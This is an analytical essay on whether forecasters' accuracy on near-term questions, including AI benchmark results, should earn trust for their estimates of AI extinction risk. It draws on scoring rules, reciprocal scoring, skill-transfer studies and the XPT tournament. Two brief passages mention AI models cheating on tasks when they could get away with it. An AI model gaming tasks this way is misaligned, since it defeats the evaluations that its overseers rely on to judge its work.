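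Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and his co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues replied that this was like dismissing vision scientists who improve people's eyesight by 30% because the patients still can't spot predators miles away. But they conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested superforecasting teams on very rare, very harmful events. They wrote that neither side knew at what point the benefits disappear.

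Someone could start collecting such a record by asking forecasters about thousands of unlikely events each year, such as particular bridges collapsing or banks failing. That would show who can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance in engineering or finance, but not who can do so for AI takeover. The lack of comparable cases therefore seems harder to overcome than the arithmetic of scoring.

### Quiet years

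Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters can overestimate rare risks without being found out. Sempere points out that forecasters can also score well by ignoring rare risks. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who says "about 0%" every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82%, so the less accurate forecaster would usually win a ten-year competition.

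Sempere suspects that short-term forecasters may pick up habits that suit short-term questions, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think, without noticing that these habits could fail over longer periods. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave an AI of winning gold at the mathematical olympiad is consistent with this suspicion, but a single question isn't enough to confirm it.

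A forecaster who gives a disaster a lower probability scores better in years without one, but this is very weak evidence that the lower probability is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, and ten years pass without one. The probability of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.9%, if the second is, so the quiet decade favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. A reader who started out undecided between the two should now be about 52% confident in the lower estimate. It would take around 300 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1, whereas a disaster in any one year would favour the higher estimate by 100 to 1.

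Both forecasters expected each of the ten years to be quiet, and they disagreed only about whether to be 99% or 99.99% sure of it. A league table would not show this. It would put the 0.01% forecaster ahead after every year, so someone who saw only the rankings might think that the 1% forecaster had been wrong ten times in a row.

Even after a disaster, the Brier score can barely distinguish a forecaster who gave it a small chance from one who called it impossible. If Sempere's catastrophe happens once in 50 years, a forecaster who always said 2% gets an average Brier score of 0.0196, and one who always said 0% gets 0.0200. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend logarithmic scoring for this reason in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can raise.

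Narayanan and Kapoor think this harsh penalty pushes risk estimates up, because a forecaster who is unsure where the risk lies within a wide range has good reason to report the higher end. But as they mention in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each value is. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the best answer is about 0.5%. The forecaster should also use that probability when deciding what to do, because there is a 50% chance that the risk really is 1%, so the higher estimate isn't a distortion.

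Scholars also disagree about whether scoring rules should deliberately favour higher estimates. Some argue that underestimating existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it and that scores should reflect this. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock think favouring higher estimates would damage forecasters' credibility. They want forecasters to give unbiased estimates and policymakers to decide how cautious to be.

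With most disasters, people can still score the forecasts after the event. A forecaster who kept warning of a pandemic would have looked much better in 2020 than in 2019. But people can score forecasts of extinction only while humanity survives, so those who gave the highest probabilities will always have the worst scores. This would be true whether the risk was one in a million or 20%, so their poor scores on this question are hardly evidence against them. Nor are the scores evidence that they are right, because someone whose estimate was far too high would also score poorly.

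Sempere also points out that if a forecast persuades people that a risk is high, they may take precautions that prevent the disaster, and the forecast will then look wrong. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk if nobody takes precautions, but that estimate can't be checked once people have taken them. Sempere adds that prizes don't work well, because a forecaster who expects AI to bring either extinction or unimaginable wealth has little reason to care about a prize that arrives after either outcome.

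### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by scoring forecasts against other forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, splitting them into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast. Organisers can then score a forecast for 2100 as soon as both teams have answered.

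The method relies on forecasters expecting each other to try hard. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if they all think the others are aiming for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on. They could also settle on a less accurate one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the careful work, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same number, the careful answer becomes the only stable one.

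A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams whose members share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for facts that people can look up, but less well for a correct argument that most of the other team will read and reject.

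An experiment in June 2021 tested the method on ten questions about the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. It randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the true answers, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group scored against the true answers, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored against the true answers (−0.51 against −0.61).

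This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting skilled forecasters makes them try about as hard, and do about as well, as rewarding them for accuracy. But the questions were about events less than four weeks away, which the superforecasters had real skill at predicting. Those who took the same survey had a median of −0.87 on the main measure, so their forecasts were good ones to match. Using the method for extinction assumes that skilled forecasters are also good at predicting extinction, which is what a reader deciding whether to transfer trust wants to know.

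A second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. Without communicating, the teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the low rank they gave a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They considered a three-week stay-at-home order the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although the one the forecasters had in mind was stricter than most real ones. But their median estimate of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. Teams rewarded for predicting each other can score well even when both make the same mistake.

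Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept this limit in their paper on existential risk, writing that reciprocal scoring offers "only intersubjective truth". They suggest using it alongside questions that do resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful about its use for AI risk, and question whether more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to study. FRI used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament and then published the medians, so future forecasters could start from those numbers and adjust them slightly. Estimates might then converge over the years without anyone having learned anything about AI. Goldman's point about experts who copy each other applies here, because if 50 forecasters all started from the same published median, their agreement could add little information to it.

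### Whether governments can use such estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a government that restricted the open release of AI models, for instance, would owe an explanation to the companies and people who lose out. Citing a forecaster's good record isn't enough if that record doesn't show how well they can forecast extinction. In FRI's tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters, so a government could find a respectable estimate to support almost any policy.

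Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials would understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They accept the use of AI milestone forecasts in policy, and they agree that success at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others, but they object to extending that trust to forecasts of extinction.

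The main reply is that governments can't avoid relying on some estimate. Tetlock and colleagues made this argument against Taleb two years before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It applies to both, although Taleb's side favoured strong precautions against catastrophic risks and Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development. Precautions are expensive, so a government has to choose which dangers to prepare for, based partly on how likely it thinks each one is, even if it never writes down a number. If governments had no way to dismiss improbable stories, anyone with a frightening one could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

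Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice relies on such judgments. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which avoids the need for a precise number. But they also reject restrictions on AI development and say these are likely to increase existential risk. That is a claim about how a policy would change a probability that, on their account, nobody can estimate. They could answer that the direction of a change is easier to judge than its size, but they would still need an argument for the direction.

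They have a better defence in the burden of proof. They set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, because people in current debates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. On this view, whoever wants a restriction has to make the case for it. That principle is reasonable for many laws, but it is less convincing when doing nothing could expose people to a large risk they haven't agreed to, since those people would be owed an explanation too.

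Others think a rough estimate is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. This argument applies whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but the reader still has to believe that it is at least 1%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Either risk would justify spending on research, but the 1% risk could justify far more burdensome restrictions. Governments cannot currently use any forecaster's record to determine which of the two estimates is closer to the truth.

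So the reply shows that governments need some view of the risk, but not that they should take it from the people with the best scores. Tetlock and colleagues come closer to showing this with the example of a US president who receives CIA briefings on early signs of a pandemic in autumn 2019. They ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had shown evidence of their past accuracy. The president probably would have been, and with good reason, because those briefers could have built a record on earlier outbreaks. People who brief governments on AI extinction can't do the same, although they could build a record on smaller harms from AI that happen often enough to score.

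## Studies of whether forecasting skill carries over between subjects

People often say that forecasting skill is limited to one subject. If that were completely true, neither a good record on AI capabilities nor a superforecaster's record on world politics would be a reason to trust someone's view of AI risk. Researchers could test this directly by having the same people forecast two unrelated subjects, such as elections and drug trials, and checking whether those who did well on one also did well on the other.

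They would have to allow for luck, which makes skill look more domain-specific than it is. The correlation between people's scores on the two subjects would be roughly

r × √(v₁ × v₂)

where r is again the correlation between the two skills, and v₁ and v₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. If half of the variation in each set is luck, the scores will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if the two skills are identical. A correlation of 0.3 between the scores would mean a correlation of 0.6 between the skills.

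The main studies of forecasting skill gave people a single batch of questions, so they provide more evidence about v than about r. Mellers and colleagues analysed IARPA's first forecasting competition, and *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analysed a later one. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gave superforecasters a set of reasoning tasks. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour, and *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* describes the people and questions used to develop it.

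| Study | People | Questions | Time span | Comparison between subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues | 743 forecasters | 199 on world politics and economics | Open for 109 days on average | Between regions of the world |
| Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2018 data | 326 volunteers | 188 on world events | Open for 68 days on average | None |
| Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2019 data | 547 paid online workers | 398 on world events | Open for 87 days on average | None |
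| Mellers, Baker and colleagues | 340 people in one survey and 343 in another, including 173 and 67 superforecasters | Reasoning tasks | No forecasts | Forecasting with reasoning |
| Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues | 1,194 participants | 32 on finance, politics, technology and energy | About a month ahead in the last round | Subjects mixed together |

### Skill within world politics

In IARPA's first competition, people forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the next few months and whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, when each person had attempted only about 15. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining 174 questions. The reliability of people's scores over the two years was 0.88, so most of the variation between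 forecasters came from skill.

They also sorted the questions by region, by answer format and by how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the variation. This is evidence that skill carries over, since a forecaster who was good on the eurozone was probably also good on China. But all the questions were about politics and economics, and someone who reads the international news every day might get better at all of them. No question stayed open longer than 418 days, so the results don't show whether the same people would do well on forecasts for 2050.

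Some of the traits that correlated with accuracy would be useful in any subject, but others wouldn't. The correlation was 0.22 for both intelligence and political knowledge, and 0.10 for open-minded thinking. Intelligence would still help a forecaster who switched from politics to drug trials, but knowledge of the UN would be of little use.

Intelligence was also less closely related to accuracy after practice. Scores on a test of visual puzzles had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. If practice makes intelligence less important, intelligence may matter more for forecasts of extinction, which nobody has had any practice making. However, the leading people on both sides of the AI risk debate are probably all well above average in intelligence, so intelligence wouldn't help a reader choose between them.

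Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu compared each person's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the other half. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.40 for the volunteers and 0.54 to 0.66 for the paid workers, depending on how accuracy was measured. It was probably lower for the volunteers because they answered only 14 questions each on average, compared with 55 for the workers, so luck affected their scores more. A full set of scores is more reliable than half a set, so these correlations imply a reliability (v) of about 0.55 for the volunteers' scores over the whole season and 0.7 to 0.8 for the workers'.

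Tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with facts such as age and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy on later questions among volunteers and 11% among workers. Adding people's past forecasts raised these figures to as much as 57% and 53%. So some people are consistently better for reasons the tests mostly don't measure. The cause could be a habit that works in any subject, or something specific to world politics, such as knowing which news sources to trust.

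Effort mattered a lot. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their accuracy so far did. Volunteers who made many forecasts were often revising earlier ones. Anyone can do that in any subject, but it takes effort. Someone who revises their AI capability forecasts every month but hasn't reconsidered their estimate of extinction risk since 2022 isn't using the same method for both.

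Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu call it an open question how well their results would apply in other domains. They suspect that past performance would be even more informative in subjects that forecasters know well, but they didn't test this.

### Tests of general reasoning

Mellers, Baker and colleagues tested whether superforecasters also reason better than other people. In one task, participants imagined intercepting a coded message from a team about to launch a missile, either the Red Team or the Blue Team. The message used a particular cipher and a low radio frequency. Before deciding who had sent it, participants could look at two of four records, which showed how often each team used each cipher and each frequency. Learning that the Red Team often uses this cipher helps little unless you also know how often the Blue Team uses it, so the sensible choice is to look up the same feature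 for both teams. In earlier experiments, people often chose two records that couldn't identify the sender.

In other tasks, participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible", or revised probabilities given new information. Superforecasters matched or outperformed ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on these tasks.

The message task takes the same reasoning as seeing that fast AI progress can't decide between two views of AI risk that both expected it. Superforecasters may therefore be less likely than most people to treat that progress as evidence for one view over the other. But the study didn't test whether they could forecast a new subject. One of its surveys mentioned an HIV vaccine reaching the market by 2030 and private trips to the moon by 2040, but only to find out what numbers people attached to the wording. The superforecasters had also worked in teams,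 while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, so part of any advantage may have come from the superforecasters' experience in the competition.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* comes closer to measuring a general skill. It combines reasoning tasks with some real forecasting questions. Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report that it explains 75% of the variance in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters.

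Part of that 75% comes from forecasting questions predicting performance on other forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post by a superforecaster on Telling the Future, describes an earlier version of the test that explained more than 60% of the variation. It says the reasoning tasks alone explained something like 40%, a correlation of about 0.63. These tasks include continuing patterns and recognising that 1 in 10 is more than 9 in 100. They could hardly predict accuracy this well across finance, politics, technology and energy questions if forecasting depended only on knowing the subject. So forecasting skill is almost certainly not entirely specific to a subject, at least for questions that resolve within a month or so.

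The result is less useful for choosing between two good forecasters. According to Telling the Future, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, and it may not measure whatever makes elite forecasters better than competent ones. A third of the superforecasters who took the test scored below the 75th percentile. A very poor record on ordinary questions may therefore be a stronger reason to distrust someone's risk claims than an excellent record is to trust them. Someone who thinks 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10 will probably make mistakes about AI risk too, but avoiding that error is only weak evidence that someone's views on alignment are correct.

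### What specialists add

Specialists often don't easily beat everyone else at forecasting in their own field, which suggests that skill is not mostly a matter of knowing the subject. Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, looking forward from 1988, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power in a coup. According to a summary by Mellers and colleagues, the experts frequently struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

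Superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts without being subject specialists. According to Mellers, Baker and colleagues, they included lawyers, pharmacists and photographers, and the forecasting competition covered too many topics for anyone to master them all.

Social scientists forecast social trends only slightly more accurately than non-experts. R-bloggers' *Telling the future is hard* (2023) describes a study in which the difference was statistically significant only for life satisfaction, political polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers. Almost no one in either group foresaw how far implicit bias against African Americans would fall. In the XPT, too, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the Forecasting Research Institute found was not significant.

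Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 20 studies of what predicts forecasting skill and put the measures into five categories, roughly in order of how well they work. Past accuracy came first, followed by agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as how often people revise their forecasts, and psychological traits. Expertise came last, and included qualifications, publications, tests of knowledge and people's own opinions of how much they know.

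The superforecasters beat the intelligence analysts without specialist knowledge, so they must have been relying on something more general. This suggests that forecasting skill does carry over between subjects, though people sometimes cite the poor record of specialists as evidence that it doesn't. The social scientists' results are harder to interpret. If experts and non-experts do about equally well, general skill may matter most, or the trends may be so hard to predict that nobody has much skill.

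The same evidence poses problems for both sides of the AI risk debate. It weakens the argument for accepting high risk estimates because they come from AI researchers, since working in the field is a poor predictor of forecasting accuracy. But the evidence comes mostly from questions that a well-informed generalist could research in an afternoon. A superforecaster can look up the history of Greek debt ratings, whereas there is no equivalent history of AI systems capable enough to take control from humans.

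### Patterns and feedback

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for expert intuition that help explain when specialists do well. The field must have regular patterns, and feedback must come soon enough for people to learn them. Mellers, Baker and colleagues list meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own fields, and parole officers, judges and investment managers as groups that have made inaccurate predictions. Meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained, while parole officers may wait years to find out whether someone reoffends and never learn what the people who stayed in prison would have done.

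Capability forecasts partly meet both conditions. However, benchmarks stop being useful once AI systems get nearly everything right, and a new training method can change the pace of progress, so intuitions based on last year's results can quickly go out of date.

Claims about catastrophe meet neither condition. Researchers who have spent 20 years building AI systems may have excellent intuitions about what the next one will be able to do, but if they feel just as sure about extinction, their certainty is no better a guide than Kahneman's was about officer candidates. Smaller claims about risk are in between. For instance, researchers can measure how often each new AI model cheats on a set of tasks, so people who predict cheating can learn from their mistakes.

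Mellers and colleagues found consistent skill among forecasters of world politics, a subject in which skill seemed hard to acquire. They note that it changes constantly, that feedback on most questions takes a long time, and that forecasters have to rely on subjective judgment. The forecasters probably did well partly because they didn't rely on intuition alone. Some were trained to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch out for wishful thinking, and some worked in teams whose members criticised each other's reasoning. Trained forecasters were somewhat more accurate, and those in teams were more accurate by a larger margin.

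The competition also gave participants feedback they wouldn't normally have had, by recalculating everyone's Brier score whenever a question closed. So organisers can improve the conditions for learning, but only on questions that resolve. They could do this for forecasts about AI systems cheating, but not for forecasts about extinction.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems also make forecasts, and researchers can test them on far more questions than a person would answer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's questions about future events come from prediction markets and databases. When it began in 2024, the best models did only about as well as the median of a group of human forecasters, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models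 had matched superforecasters.

Others dispute this. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were given. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared current AI models with superforecasters' predictions from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, which matters a great deal for extreme events.

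Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 AI models forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse. Some of these quantities came from a computer strategy game in which civilisations expand and go to war. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks made better forecasts for the near future (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones for the most distant dates (−0.42). The more capable models raised their highest estimates to match the growth, which led to huge errors when it stopped. They still did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, so a benchmark like ForecastBench would not have revealed the problem.

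To find the cause, Merrill and his colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. More capable models again did worse than less capable ones (−0.62). They did better when the growth was linear and followed by the same kind of drop (0.61). On real measles outbreaks in the United States from 1928 to 1962, as in the strategy game, more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead and worse at 20 weeks ahead.

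Knowledge of the subject didn't reliably make forecasts more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Understanding a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it either. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances made after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the method that had led to an advance 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. But when asked whether particular advances would happen by a given date, it was right only 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57%. Some of these questions were altered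 versions of real findings, which may make them harder than ordinary forecasts.

This evidence is only suggestive about human forecasters, because AI models may fail for different reasons than people do, and newer models may do better. Still, it illustrates how a good record on ordinary questions could mislead. Someone who has correctly extrapolated fast AI progress for ten years may be slow to expect a break in the trend, whether a long pause or a catastrophe. And someone who can explain in detail how an AI takeover might work may still have little idea whether one will happen.

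### Test questions with known answers

Governments sometimes need an estimate that nobody can check in time, such as the chance that a dam will fail in the next century. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a way to weight experts' estimates by how well the experts answer test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to these questions, but the experts probably don't. For the dam, the organisers might ask how much water leaked through a similar dam in a particular year.

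In the usual version, experts give a range for each answer as well as a best guess. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that poorly less than once in 100,000 attempts. An expert whose calibration is bad enough may get no weight. Experts can't get a high weight just by giving enormous ranges, since the method also rewards narrow ones.

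Researchers can cross-validate this sort of weighting by setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu did this, using past forecasts instead of test questions to measure skill. In the 2018 data, they estimated people's skill from the first 60 questions, fitted their model on the next 64 and tested it on the last 64. Giving more weight to more accurate people improved the group forecast's average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, from 0.271 with equal weights to 0.238, or 12%. In the 2019 data, the score improved from 0.339 to 0.324, or about 4%. Weights based only on psychological tests and background facts did almost as well in 2018 (0.239) but not in 2019 (0.331).

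They also tried something closer to Cooke's method, giving forecasters a true-or-false quiz on current affairs and asking how confident they were in each answer. People who were overconfident on the quiz tended to be worse forecasters, but the correlation was only about −0.14, and the results were inconsistent. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu describe this as a narrow attempt, so it isn't strong evidence against Cooke's method. But if a quiz on world affairs is such a weak guide to who can forecast world affairs, organisers should be cautious about using quizzes on one subject to choose forecasters for another.

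Cooke's method requires test questions to draw on the same knowledge as the question of interest. AI benchmark questions would be convenient test questions for AI risk because they are plentiful and resolve quickly, but they bear mainly on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that powerful AI is possible and affordable.

Organisers could instead use different test questions for different premises. Questions about benchmark results could set the weights for the first premise, and questions about companies' spending on AI could set them for the premise about incentives to build it. Questions about how AI systems behave when they could get away with cheating would be more relevant to the alignment premise. No test questions would help with his ethical premise, that losing control would be a catastrophe.

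The choice of test questions could easily determine a panel's risk estimate when members are weighted by their scores. Suppose one member puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%, like the median worried participant and the median sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. If the worried member scores better and gets three quarters of the weight, the panel's estimate is about 15%. If the sceptic scores better on a different set of questions and gets three quarters of the weight, the estimate is about 5%. One member might do better on questions about AI benchmarks and the other on questions about world politics, and both sets would look like fair tests of forecasting skill.

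Questions about steady trends could also favour forecasters who do badly when a trend breaks. Merrill and colleagues found that the AI models with the best short-term forecasts of fast growth were often the worst at forecasting the longer term, when the growth had stopped. If people are similar, organisers would need to include test questions about trends that broke, and ask for full ranges as well as yes-or-no answers.

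Some checks don't need known answers, so organisers could apply them directly to estimates of extinction risk. One is consistency, or whether people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Mellers, Baker and colleagues describe a study in which 27 doctors estimated the probability of heart failure for 45 patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, the two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. Another check is coherence, or whether someone's probabilities fit together. For example, if a forecaster gives probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises, their probability for the whole chain should be close to the product of the six.

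Most studies found a weak link between coherence and accuracy, but in some forecasting studies, giving more weight to coherent people made the group's forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. A forecaster whose estimates of extinction risk contradict each other, or change from month to month for no reason, probably deserves less trust, however good their benchmark forecasts were. But a worried forecaster and a sceptic could both meet these standards and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

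## A tournament that compared short-term accuracy with beliefs about extinction

The XPT, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, is a more direct test of whether trust should transfer from capability forecasts to risk claims. Participants forecast events in the next few years, including AI test scores, and also estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. FRI could later check whether the people who did best on the near-term questions were more or less worried about extinction than the other participants.

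### Four months of argument

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

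The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Some of the experts probably got their views on AI risk from the same few sources, so Goldman's point about experts who copy each other applies to them.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts and could revise their numbers. FRI next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate. Finally, participants saw what the other groups had written and could revise once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

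FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. It also offered prizes for well-argued written explanations, so participants had a financial reason to persuade each other.

Few participants changed their minds. That might mean the arguments on both sides were weak, but some participants gave more mundane reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said they lost motivation because everything took longer than expected, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics.

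### How far apart the two groups were

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. The table shows the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
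| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was 200 times as high. The superforecasters also disagreed widely with one another. In a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the tournament's data analysts reported that a superforecaster had initially put the chance of AI extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. At least one other had put it at zero.

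The experts might have been more worried only because they expected powerful AI sooner. A survey after the tournament roughly tested this by having participants assume that AGI would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would.

Among survey respondents, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap narrowed from a factor of nine to a factor of six. The comparison isn't exact because the survey question didn't specify AI as the cause. But most of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed the same AI progress, so even a perfect record of predicting when AGI will arrive would leave most of it unresolved.

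Participants' extinction estimates may also have depended on the answer format. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower if they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than if they answered in percentages. An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. If the format did affect participants' answers, any link between those answers and accuracy would be harder to detect.

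### The first scores

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI published the scores. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, with 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

Participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

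FRI explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. These questions therefore gave skilled forecasters little chance to show that they could improve on the algorithms.

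Forecasters who expected little change did poorly on questions about AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual results of three language model tests and the mathematical olympiad.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
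| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. They had also underestimated spending on AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament's forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had already proved wrong when the summary came out.

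Participants overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

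### Accuracy and worry

FRI calculated the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of several long-term risks, and reports that the coefficients were "all close to zero" and that none was statistically significant. It also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared each group's median risk estimates. Again, it found no consistent tendency for more accurate participants to give higher or lower estimates. FRI concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

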